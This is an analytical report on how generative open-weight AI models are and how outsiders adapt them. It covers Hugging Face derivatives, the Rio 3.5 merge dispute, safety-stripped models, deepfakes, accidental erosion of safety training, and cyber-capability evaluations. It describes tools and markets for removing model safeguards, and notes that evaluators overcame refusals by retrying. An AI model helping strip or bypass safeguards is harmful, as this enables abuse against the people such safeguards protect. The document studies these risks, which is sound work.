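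PC users also depended on a few companies, including Microsoft. But a programmer who wrote a spreadsheet program in the 1980s supplied most of what made it useful, and the operating system only had to keep running it. A fine-tuned model, by contrast, gets nearly all its ability from the base model. If developers stopped releasing weights, people could keep adapting the existing models for years, but hosted models would get further ahead of anything they could make.

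This bears on a well-known reply to Zittrain, which he quotes in his book. In an earlier version of his review, Post argued that locked-down devices need not replace open ones. Adding 500 million locked TiVos to a world with 400 million open PCs does not make the PCs less generative. But Post's example assumes that the PCs remain in use and remain worth building on. It is safer to assume that models will remain in use than it was with PCs, because weights do not wear out and anyone can copy them. It is less safe to assume that they will remain worth building on, because a model that was impressive two years ago may now be a poor place to start.

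Post also asked how Zittrain, or anybody, could know that generative systems will not sustain themselves. The short history of open-weight models gives Post some support. Nobel and colleagues used Meta's Llama as their main example in 2024, but by December 2026 the highest-ranked open-weight models came from Moonshot AI in China and, among American developers, from Amazon. These new suppliers appeared without anyone planning it. However, they were companies with the money to train large models, not the hobbyists and small firms that had been building on Llama. The open-weight ecosystem may survive the loss of any one developer, but it could not easily survive if they all decided that releases no longer served their interests.

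Hardware requirements further limit who can contribute. The most heavily compressed version of Ergo is 626 gigabytes. A top consumer graphics card has about 32 gigabytes of memory, so it would take twenty of them just to hold the weights, and fine-tuning usually needs more memory than running a model. People who cannot afford this can use a small model, as most downloaders do, rent a large machine for a few hours, or pay a company to host an open-weight model. The hosting company becomes a gatekeeper, but a dissatisfied customer can use the same model through a competitor, which is impossible when one developer holds the only copy.

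The Sorbian teacher would probably choose a smaller model than GLM-5.2, which would give her somewhat less leverage but much more accessibility. Zittrain's theory has no formula for deciding whether that makes the smaller model more generative.

### Is generativity a cause or a result?

The Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy researchers, made a more basic objection in its 2008 review of Zittrain's book. It said he sometimes treated generativity as a feature of tools, as when he compared duct tape with anchor bolts, and sometimes as a feature of the relations between tools and people. The reviewer thought that human minds do the generating, and that politics, economics and history mostly determine how free they are to do it, which would make generativity "an outcome rather than a design property". Zittrain's extreme case of a controlled device was the North Korean radio,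 which receives only official broadcasts. The reviewer thought these radios showed what a dictatorship can do, and that a better radio would not have solved the problem.

Zittrain defined generativity by its input, contributions from many kinds of people, and its output, unanticipated change. He also wrote that it depends on social behaviour as well as technical design, so who uses a tool, and how, affects whether it is generative.

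Design still affects whose permission people need. Zittrain conceded that CompuServe could have built something like a wiki for its subscribers, and the review used this concession against him. But CompuServe would have had to decide to build it, whereas Ward Cunningham could simply put his wiki on the internet. Similarly, because GLM-5.2's weights are released, the Sorbian teacher can retrain it without first persuading a company that her few pupils are worth its time.

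The objection is still a useful warning. Publishing weights lets outsiders change a model, but it does not give them a reason to do so, or the money and skill they need. Most public models on Hugging Face have almost no downloads. A law requiring developers to publish weights might lead to very little invention, even if many models were released, if hardware stayed expensive or licences forbade the most interesting uses.

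The argument can also become circular. If "generative" just means that outsiders have made many new things with a model, then the model's generativity cannot explain why they made them. To avoid this, Zittrain's five factors can be treated as possible causes and examined separately from what people have done with the weights. A model could do well on every factor and still lead only to slight variations on itself. It would then fall short of his definition, which requires change that nobody anticipated.

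## What have outsiders built from released weights?

Most models that outsiders publish do the same kind of job as the models they came from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, compared the task label on each Hugging Face model, such as "text generation" or "image classification", with its parent's label and found that the two differed in 23% of cases. Even a new label may reflect an ordinary step, such as turning a general language model into a spam filter. The number of derivatives therefore overstates how much unanticipated change released weights have produced, although outsiders have put a few models to uses that the original developers almost certainly never considered.

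### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer and colleagues collected the records of all 1.86 million models then public on the site. People who upload a derivative can name its parent in a tag, which also records whether they made it by fine-tuning, compression, merging or training an adapter (a small separate file of corrections, like the refrigerator firm's). The researchers followed these tags from child to parent to rebuild family trees, so they could find only the parents that people had declared. They also treated different sizes of a developer's model as separate families.

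One of the smaller trees, with 146 descendants, starts with IBM's language model Granite 3.1. Eighteen of the descendants were made directly from it, thirteen as compressed copies and five as fine-tuned versions. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own, but the tree still reached five generations. Compressed copies usually have no descendants because people download them to run, not to develop further.

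Most trees are broad and shallow, since many people adapt the original model and few adapt somebody else's adaptation. A few branches, however, run to nearly 40 generations. Counts by Laufer and colleagues imply that, of 191,072 fine-tuned models with a known parent, 40,922, or 21%, had a parent that was itself fine-tuned from another model. For 10,965, or 6% of the total, the grandparent was also fine-tuned from another model. Zittrain's fifth factor, transferability, therefore has some practical importance here, though most fine-tuners start directly from the original.

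### What changes from parent to child

Laufer and colleagues compared the text of models' records and found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other, on average, more than either resembled the parent. If people changed models in random directions, each model would resemble its parent more than its siblings. The result suggests that people who have probably never met tend to make the same kinds of changes.

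One such change is to the licence, which differed between parent and child in about 15% of 320,065 recorded links. Most of these changes were from restrictive to permissive licences. For example, Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the licence, and it prohibits some uses, such as sexual chatbots. When the licence on a Gemma derivative changes, the new one is most often Apache-2.0 or MIT, two standard open-source licences without such prohibitions. People have also released derivatives under licences that allow commercial use when the original model's licence forbids it.

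Laufer and colleagues suggest that the appeal of openness outweighs the fear of enforcement. Carelessness could produce much the same pattern, because choosing a familiar licence is quicker than reading the parent model's. Whatever legal force the new licence has, the next person to download the model may never learn of the original terms.

Large base models tend to list many languages, while their fine-tuned derivatives tend to list one or a handful, most often English. More than three-quarters of the models that list any language include English, and Chinese comes second at 4.4%. A model labelled only "English" may still work in other languages, since uploaders choose what to declare. But the pattern is discouraging for the Upper Sorbian teacher. She is free to fine-tune a model for her pupils, but outsiders have put most of their effort into English, which the original developers already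 served well.

Documentation gets thinner too. A parent model's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards whose wording indicates that a program wrote them. After several generations, a user may have little idea what data went into a model or whose conditions apply to it.

### Who makes the models people download

Family trees include every declared derivative, whether or not anybody uses it. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied downloads instead. The team, which included several Hugging Face employees, used the company's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day. They also left out models with fewer than 200 downloads, which removed more than half of all models but only 2.4% of downloads.

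For most of their trends, they counted only downloads of models less than a year old, because old software keeps fetching old models. For example, the automated tests for vLLM, a program for running models, repeatedly download a small Meta model that hardly anyone uses for anything else.

The team also hired people to examine 2,875 of the most popular models, which together accounted for about half of all downloads. Among these, companies lost their majority:

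| Maker of the model | Share of downloads, up to 2022 | Share of downloads, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 37.0% |
| Individuals | 16.5% | 38.7% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 5.4% |

Part of this shift reflects who packages models rather than who trains them. Lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, which mainly convert other developers' models into smaller or more convenient formats, received over 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. If somebody downloads a compressed DeepSeek model from lmstudio-community, the download counts toward that group in the ranking, though DeepSeek did nearly all the work.

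Longpre and colleagues therefore reran some of their analysis, crediting each download to the developer of the original base model. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top twenty still rose from about 20% to more than half, so downloads did spread away from the largest companies.

Downloads may not stay spread across many developers. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of model downloads. Their share collapsed after the release of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator that thousands of hobbyists adapted. In 2025 concentration began to rise again, this time around Chinese companies. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen took 14% of downloads of recent models.

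China also overtook the United States, by 17.1% to 15.8%, after American organisations had held more than 60% of the market before late 2022. To protect privacy, the researchers did not assign individuals to countries, and many online groups have no home country. The national shares therefore exclude well over half of recent downloads, and nobody can tell from the study which country's residents contribute most.

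Models adapted two or more times had a modest share of downloads, at least 7% among the popular models that people examined by hand. The share may differ among the hundreds of thousands of less popular models.

### Rio de Janeiro's model

A list of AI developers would probably miss city governments, but in April 2026 Rio de Janeiro announced Rio 3 Open, a family of six models from IplanRio, its municipal technology company. AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026), a software developer's blog post, collects the details. IplanRio's president reportedly said that his team had modified Qwen. The city planned to use the models to watch security cameras for suspicious activity, analyse financial accountability documents, generate images and videos, and answer residents' questions.

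In mid-June IplanRio released Rio 3.5 Open, a model with 397 billion parameters, and described it as a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with further training. On 14 June a GitHub user called 00INDEX objected on behalf of Nex-AGI, a laboratory in Shanghai. The user alleged that IplanRio had averaged Qwen with N2 Pro, a model that Nex-AGI had made by fine-tuning Qwen, and had done no training of its own.

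Nex-AGI could test this because all three sets of weights were public. If Rio's weights are a weighted average, with a share *α* from Nex and the rest from Qwen, then

*Rio = α × Nex + (1 − α) × Qwen*

and subtracting Qwen from both sides gives

*Rio − Qwen = α × (Nex − Qwen)*

In every part of the model, then, the difference between Rio and Qwen should be the same fraction of the difference between Nex and Qwen. Separate training would be very unlikely to produce this pattern. Nex-AGI reported values of *α* between about 0.57 and 0.59 across the parts it described, with a close fit in each. It also removed the built-in instruction telling the model it was Rio, then asked the model 120 questions about its identity. The model called itself Nex in 95 answers and Rio in none.

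The blogger had not repeated the analysis, but IplanRio soon confirmed the main point. In *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de*, an article for the Brazilian news site TecMundo, Gonçalves (2026) reported that the company had admitted merging the two models and blamed human error for the missing credit. The company said it had uploaded test files by mistake and that the finished version had received further training. In the corrected model card, *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*, prefeitura-rio names both parent models, apologises and promises the right files.

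Nex-AGI's complaint was about credit, since the licences on both parents allowed anyone to modify the models. Nex-AGI had contributed something substantial. When AkitaOnRails gave the two parents the same programming task, Qwen scored 42 out of 100 and N2 Pro scored 83. One task is weak evidence, but it suggests that a laboratory can greatly improve a model it did not create, and that a city can then acquire the improvement through some arithmetic on the models' weights. IplanRio told Gonçalves that it chose merging partly because it needed little computing.

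Rio also shows how a model's licence can change from one release to the next. IplanRio released its model under the MIT licence, although both parents used Apache-2.0, which requires anyone who redistributes a work to keep its notices. The maker of a compressed copy, *Rio 3.5 Open 397B GGUF*, noticed the confusion, credited both parents and changed the licence back to Apache-2.0. Two weeks after the complaint, a separate upload, Manusagents' *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, still carried the original description, which left Nex out of its account of the model's origin.

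### What download counts leave out

On 20 June the page for Rio 3.5 showed 190,694 downloads in the previous month. Much of that total probably came from automated requests and partial downloads, since very few organisations could run the model and a full copy would take up about 800 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. That many full copies would add up to some 150 million gigabytes. PromptLayer's *Rio-3.0-Open* (2026), a software company's listing for one of the city's earlier models, gives 148,000 downloads and five likes.

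In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared downloads and likes across a wider set of models. They started with the 2.67 million models that were public on 28 February 2026 and removed those that were very new or very small. Only 7% of the remaining 967,002 had at least two likes. Among that 7%, downloads and likes had a correlation of 0.36 (a value of 1 would mean that they ranked the models identically). Likes are also a poor measure of use, because most people who find a model useful never click the like button.

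Neither number measures what people did with a model. A single download may serve every customer of a large company or sit unopened on a student's laptop. The figures would count the refrigerator firm once, when it downloaded the base model, and would not record its use of the model after that. If the firm kept its own version private, that version would not appear in any family tree. Published derivatives may therefore be a misleading sample, because they leave out work that people kept private for commercial or personal reasons.

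The counts are still good enough to judge part of Zittrain's definition. Many people and organizations publish derivatives, even if most of their models attract no attention. They are also varied, including hobbyists, companies, universities and a city government, but the heavy use of English suggests that much of the world is missing.

Coordination is harder to judge. Nobody assigns the work, and IplanRio used N2 Pro without consulting Nex-AGI. But people use the same few training programs and get convenient copies from the same few groups, which may help explain why sibling models resemble each other. This shared reliance would matter more under Zittrain's 2006 definition than under his 2008 one, which allowed contributors to work together.

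### Invited and unforeseen uses

IplanRio defended its merge by saying that the parent models' licences encourage others to modify them. A general invitation like this does not rule out generativity. Microsoft wanted outsiders to write Windows programs, and Zittrain still counted the results as generative because Microsoft did not know what they would write. The useful question is therefore whether a developer could easily have predicted a particular use.

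By that standard, the most popular derivatives contribute little. They are compressed copies, which developers often publish themselves, so it is hardly surprising that others make them too. These copies matter to Zittrain's theory mainly because they let people with ordinary computers take part. Rio's plans were also fairly predictable, because reading documents and answering questions are standard tasks for a language model, although Alibaba probably did not expect a Brazilian city to combine Qwen with another laboratory's version of it.

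A developer may also foresee a use and object to it. Google prohibited building a sexual chatbot from Gemma, so it must have expected that somebody would try. Such a chatbot would be unauthorised but anticipated, as would most models stripped of their safeguards.

What outsiders built from Stable Diffusion was closer to what Zittrain had in mind. Within about a year of its release in 2022, image generators of its type rose from under 1% to 20% of Hugging Face downloads. Hobbyists built libraries of small add-ons that each added an artistic style to the model. Its developers could have predicted that people would want new styles, but not which ones.

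They would have had more trouble predicting adetailer, a set of small models from a user called Bingsu. These models find faces and hands in a generated picture so that other software can redraw the ones that came out badly. They use YOLO, a family of object detectors that researchers first designed in the 2010s to find things like cars and dogs in photographs, years before hobbyists were generating pictures. In Longpre and colleagues' ranking for the whole period, adetailer had 2.9% of downloads, the same share as BERT, Google's widely used language model.

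Biologists have taken a text model further from its original purpose. In 2023, researchers in David van Dijk's laboratory at Yale fine-tuned GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had trained on web pages and released in 2019. Their method, Cell2Sentence, turned measurements of each cell into a "sentence" by listing the names of its genes from most to least active. The model learned to identify a cell's type from this list and to generate a realistic list for a given type. The researchers could try the idea without convincing OpenAI of its value or even telling the company about it.

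These cases meet Zittrain's requirement of unanticipated change, but nobody has measured how common they are. Hugging Face records a model's task, language and licence, but not whether its use surprised the original developer. A researcher could measure this by comparing a random sample of derivatives with the uses each base model's developer described at release. Until someone does, the case that open-weight models lead to unanticipated uses rests mainly on memorable examples, as does Zittrain's case for the PC.

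## How are released weights turned to harmful uses?

Nobody has counted the derivatives that surprised the developers of the original models, but several teams have counted derivatives that could do harm. Most of this work covers language models with their safety training removed and image models adapted to depict a real person. People can also weaken a model's safety training accidentally, and those cases are much harder to count.

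### Makers and redistributors

Someone who has a model's weights can remove its safety training. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) traces the resulting safety-stripped models from their makers to the applications that run on them. The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 telltale terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything that 15 prolific makers had published, which gave them 17,727 candidates. OpenAI's GPT-5 rejected 30% of these as irrelevant. It classed 3,471 of the rest, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, as original safety-stripped models and 8,164 as compressed copies. The remainder were merged models and harmful datasets.

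These figures are rough. GPT-5 made a single pass and no human checked a sample of its decisions, so its error rate is unknown. The search could find only models identifiable by their names, descriptions or makers, and it did not cover other sites or private machines. Other counts also run into the thousands. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) began with 17,104 possibly relevant models on Hugging Face and, according to 10a Labs, identified about 11,000 as safety-stripped. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported more than 6,500 with relevant tags in July. Much of the difference probably comes from whether a count includes copies.

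A model with this label may still refuse some requests. 10a Labs cites an earlier study by Sokhansanj in which such models complied with 74% of unsafe requests.

A maker alters a model's weights and uploads the result, which is often too large or in the wrong format to run on an ordinary computer. A redistributor then compresses it and publishes the copy under another account. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 makers and 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of the makers also redistributed.

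Safety-stripped models come from many makers, 61% of whom published just one. Redistribution is much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the compressed copies. The busiest account takes requests from the public. Another has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, so whoever runs it may hardly notice the safety-stripped ones.

On average there are 2.4 compressed copies of each original, but the number varies widely. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 originals, or more than nine per original. Because these copies are in other people's accounts, they can remain available after the maker's page is gone.

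10a Labs saw no sign that makers and redistributors were coordinating. This closely matches Zittrain's account of generativity, in which strangers build on one another's work without a plan. The Upper Sorbian teacher would rely on the same arrangement if she wanted her model to reach colleagues with old laptops. Companies also take part. One commercial AI service paid a hobbyist to produce a version of a Mistral model with its safeguards removed, and 73 redistributed copies followed.

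### Easier to make, easier to install

Until November 2025, removing a model's safety training took some knowledge of how the model works internally. Then somebody released a tool that automated the job. People published about 89 new safety-stripped models a month in the 22 months before the release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it.

The tool probably does not explain the whole increase. 10a Labs attributes 54% of the new originals in early 2026 to it. At 338 new originals a month, that leaves about 155 that people made in other ways or without recording how, still well above the earlier average of 89. Growth may also have begun before the tool appeared, which the earlier average would not show.

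However, the number of people making models rose from about 640 to at least 1,055. About half of those who used the tool stopped after one model, compared with roughly 70% of those who used fine-tuning.

The tool improved what Zittrain calls ease of mastery, the factor on which released weights do worst. It let less skilled people contribute, as did the wiki, his example of recursive generativity.

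10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend a safety-stripped model. The number of new ones rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase in models did not lead directly to this rise, which accelerated in mid-2025, several months before the automated tool existed. The acceleration coincided with the maturing of a registry that lets programmers install a compressed copy of a model with one command.

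The instructions for 43% of the applications mention that registry, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of models is used in 30% of the applications, and 10a Labs thinks the main reason is that the registry offers it by default. Thousands of other safety-stripped models have had much less influence because nobody made them as convenient.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because programmers may have been writing more AI applications of every kind in 2025, and 10a Labs did not compare these applications with ones built on ordinary open-weight models. If the finding is right, though, ease of mastery has a limited effect. Making derivatives easier to produce increased their number, but people built on the ones that were easiest to get, and Zittrain would have counted that ease under accessibility.

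### What the applications are for

10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. These were for hacking, fraud, writing malicious software, or producing content that depends on safeguards being absent. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

The study had no category for harmless applications, so we cannot tell from it how many of the 1,232 are harmless. General chatbots make up 37% of the whole collection, and programs for processing documents another 16%. The 25% figure does not measure harm either. The applications average about seven stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, and some may never have had a user besides their author.

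People disagree about whether a model with its safeguards removed is itself made for harm. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that it only turns a model into "an answering machine". But Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, called a public store of such models "a natural magnet for the bad guys".

A security tester with permission to attack her employer's network may want the same help from a model as a criminal would. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a model that answers every question has no single purpose. The intended use is usually clearer in an application built on the model, where the developer has written instructions, connected other tools and described what the program is for.

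### Sexual images of real people

Image derivatives often leave less doubt. The small add-ons that gave Stable Diffusion new artistic styles can also enable an image model to depict a particular person. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 derivatives tagged "celebrity" on the main site for sharing image models. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024.

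The researchers then labelled by hand a smaller set of models from two families of image model on two hosts. About 2,000 of these were meant to depict identifiable people, and 96% of those depicted women. The researchers found no indication that any of the women had consented.

"Celebrity" was a loose term. More than a thousand of the models had tags linking their subjects to Instagram, and one subject had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Making such a derivative takes only a small collection of photographs and a good home computer, so people who are not famous can also be targeted.

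Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and judged each model by its name, tags and description. They therefore could not tell how many of the 34,439 models were used to make sexual pictures. About 15% had the tag "sexy" and very few had more explicit tags, but the site's rules against sexual depictions of real people gave uploaders a reason to be discreet. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) points out that the site could stop members from posting explicit pictures of real people, but could not control how they used a model after downloading it.

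Some people who lacked the skill to make a derivative paid for one. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, studied 4,847 requests that members of the same site posted between October 2023 and January 2025, offering an average reward of about six dollars. They found 323 requests to depict real people, 289 of them targeting women. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual. But most requests on the site were for add-ons, not finished pictures, and anyone who has an add-on can keep making images of the same person in any situation.

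Like the automated removal tool, this market makes the ecosystem less dependent on skill. It also adds a little coordination, because the site matches people who want a derivative with people who can make one.

Children are victims as well. The Internet Watch Foundation (2026), in *Harm without limits*, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 as showing realistic child sexual abuse. The foundation is a British charity that finds such material and works to have it taken off the internet. Girls appeared in 97% of the illegal AI images for which it recorded the child's sex. Its analysts found 3,443 videos that year, up from 13 the year before. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reported that they identified 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025.

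The foundation's page *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* cautions that these totals depend on where analysts search and what the public reports. The increase from 13 videos to 3,443 is too large to dismiss for that reason, but the exact rate of growth means little.

The foundation calls downloadable models the "tool of choice" for offenders. Some offender forums ban members who use hosted models, because the companies running those models could identify them. Offenders have fine-tuned models on pictures of known victims. One survivor, now in her twenties, was abused between the ages of three and eight. People can now use a free fine-tuned model to produce new images of her as a child.

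Broader surveys show who suffers from sexual deepfakes but not which models people used to make them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% of whom said someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They connected 50 members with deepfake pornography, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. They found manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women. The connection was often indirect, as with the 22 members whose portrait or biography appeared on a page beside a link to an "undressing" app.

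Hosted models can cause the same harm when their safeguards are weak. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that users of Grok, xAI's hosted model, produced as many as 7,751 sexualised images in an hour in January 2026. Large-scale abuse therefore does not require open weights, although xAI could change what Grok would produce, a control that developers lack over models users have downloaded.

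### Losing safety training by accident

The refrigerator firm fine-tuned its model on two thousand harmless repair reports, but this may still have made the model more likely to explain how to make a weapon. Tse and colleagues, including staff of the open-weight developer Z.ai, list this among the accident risks of releasing weights, because fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can erode a model's refusals.

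*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) traces this finding to experiments in 2023 and adds that the amount of damage depends partly on which harmless examples people use. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several explanations. One is that safety training is shallow. It comes late and changes the model relatively little, while the earlier training on enormous amounts of text has much more influence on its behaviour. Fine-tuning for another purpose can then push the model back toward how it behaved before safety training, even though nothing in the new data is about safety.

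The firm would probably never notice as long as its technicians used the model only to write reports. The trouble might begin if it used the same model to run a chat window on its website, where anyone could type anything.

Hosted models have this weakness too. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the tampering experiments used fine-tuning services that companies offer for their hosted models. But a company that runs the fine-tuned model can test it and keep a filter in front of it, whereas the refrigerator firm has to think of doing both itself.

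It is hard to say how many public derivatives have lost some of their safety training in this way. 10a Labs found safety-stripped models largely because their makers advertised them, a method that would tend to miss models whose makers don't know the safety training has weakened. To estimate the number, a researcher would have to download a sample of ordinary derivatives, put the same harmful requests to each one and to its parent, and compare the answers. Since most fine-tuned models have few downloads, a sample weighted by use would be more informative than a simple random one.

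### Did anyone see it coming?

Zittrain's definition of generativity requires unanticipated change, but most of these uses were anticipated. When OpenAI introduced its hosted image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, it removed explicit pictures from the training data and blocked prompts containing celebrities' names. The company evidently expected people to try to make sexual images and fake pictures of real people. Four months later, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with a licence, a user agreement and an explicit-image filter that users could switch off.

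The same happened with video. In July 2024 the Internet Watch Foundation warned that better AI would rapidly increase the scale and realism of child abuse imagery. The following year, capable open-weight video models became much more widely available, and the foundation's analysts began finding thousands of AI-generated abuse videos. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten popular open-weight video models and found that five had licences prohibiting intimate images made without consent. The developers of those five, like Google with its Gemma licence, had plainly anticipated this misuse. Yet no developer of the ten models reported testing whether fine-tuning could make its model produce sexual content.

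Stable Diffusion also suggests that a developer can influence how often people adapt its models for sexual content. Stability AI trained the first version on images that included pornography, filtered most of it out for the second, and apparently included it again for a later one, SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues counted 37,075 derivatives with sexual tags for the first version, 186 for the second and 19,015 for SDXL.

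Those totals exaggerate the effect of filtering, because people made few derivatives of any kind from the second version. A fairer measure is the ratio of sexual to other derivatives, which was 0.49 for the first version, 0.20 for the second and 0.69 for SDXL. Some users said they had abandoned the second version because it was bad at nudity, but it was also bad at imitating celebrities and artists, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the filter. The comparison still makes it difficult for a developer to argue that nobody could have influenced the production of sexual derivatives.

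Sexual deepfakes and safety-stripped models are mostly predictable uses of released weights, but a developer could not predict who would make them or whom they would target. Stability AI had no way of knowing that a particular student would make deepfakes of a particular classmate. By contrast, OpenAI would have struggled to predict that cell biologists would fine-tune GPT-2 on lists of genes at all.

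Harmful derivatives fit the part of Zittrain's definition about contributors, who are numerous and varied and need no one's approval, but mostly do not fit the part about unanticipated change. His theory can therefore help explain why harmful derivatives spread so widely and why they continue when any one contributor leaves, but developers can hardly use it to excuse being surprised by them. Zittrain described the internet's harmful uses as known exceptions that regulators could try to exclude, which fits these cases better than his language about unanticipated change.

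Predictions look better in hindsight because people tend to forget the warnings that came to nothing. People who warned about image models predicted the kind of harm better than its reach. At first, those who used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images without consent largely targeted celebrities. Outsiders then published ways to teach the model a new face from a few photographs, which put private individuals at risk within months. A developer could have expected the abuse of famous women and still underestimated how soon it would spread to everyone else.

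A developer has more warning that safety training can be lost by accident than the person who causes the loss. Anyone releasing weights in 2026 can read several years of research on the problem. The refrigerator firm has probably never heard of it and is likely to test only whether the reports look right.

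## How much risk does an open release add?

Some people who misuse open-weight models could have done the same harm with older software or a hosted model. To judge a release fairly, we need to know its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what closed models and existing tools make possible.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing marginal risk. The team included university researchers and staff of Hugging Face, GitHub and Meta, companies with an interest in open models. They thought the debate was so contentious partly because studies had covered different steps and left out the rest.

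### The six steps, applied to hacking

Kapoor and colleagues worked through all six steps for automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software.

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here, lone hackers, small groups or governments would use a model to search programs for flaws.
2. Establish the existing risk without open-weight models. Attackers had long used "fuzzing" tools, which feed a program strange inputs until it misbehaves. They also have a natural advantage, because they need only one usable flaw while defenders have to worry about all of them.
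3. Establish the existing defences. Organisations use several layers of protection so that one flaw does not expose everything. They search their own software with the same tools, and some pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had automated the search with one. The developer of a hosted model could monitor for such use but might not recognise it, since a security tester and a thief make similar requests.
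5. Consider how easily defences could improve. Researchers had already used language models to extend a popular fuzzing tool, and Google used them to explain what suspicious files do. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance toward attackers.

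They concluded that the marginal risk was low. When they applied the same steps to sexual images made without consent, they found a "considerable" marginal risk. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but a fine-tuned model let someone with no skill make them of a particular person, and good defences were hard to find.

They reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six had left some of the framework's steps incomplete. They did not treat this missing evidence as proof of safety. They also warned that the framework could not settle whether to release a model, because it offers no way to weigh the benefits against the risk and does not cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

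### The lag in July 2026

The conclusion about hacking dates from early 2024, when leading models completed just over 10% of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By April 2026, Anthropic's hosted Claude Mythos Preview could carry out a simulated attack on a whole company network. The fourth step now required a different comparison, based on how soon an open-weight model matches what closed models can do.

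AISI published its first answer in July 2026. It tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished code). Eighteen suited a technically minded person with little security experience, eight typically required more than ten years of such experience, and the other 44 fell in between. Each model had five attempts at each task.

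GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, separately found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6.

AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. An attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is a little under seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for hacking. AISI's overall estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore describes GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek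 V4-Pro. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

The open-weight models were also cheaper at their developers' advertised prices. AISI compared the cost of tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, as well as the cost of a full-length run on the simulated network:

| What AISI costed | Closed model | Open-weight model |
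|---|---|---|
| One narrow task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One narrow task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |
| One network run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46; DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |

AISI did not run the open-weight models through their developers' own services, so actual costs may differ. It also made no special effort to improve their performance, and thinks it may have slightly underestimated what they can do. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI overcame this by retrying a few times.

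AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks because it has far fewer simulated networks than tasks. Nobody was defending the network, and a model was not penalized for setting off alarms. When a model got stuck, AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of what it was doing over a long job.

### A wider gap for Kimi K3

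Later that month, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's new model, Kimi K3, shortly before the company was due to release the model's weights. They gave it 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and measured how far it could get toward a working exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw. The most serious result, arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The leading American models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none. On the full scale, which credits partial progress, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports scores of 76.2% for the American models, 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2.

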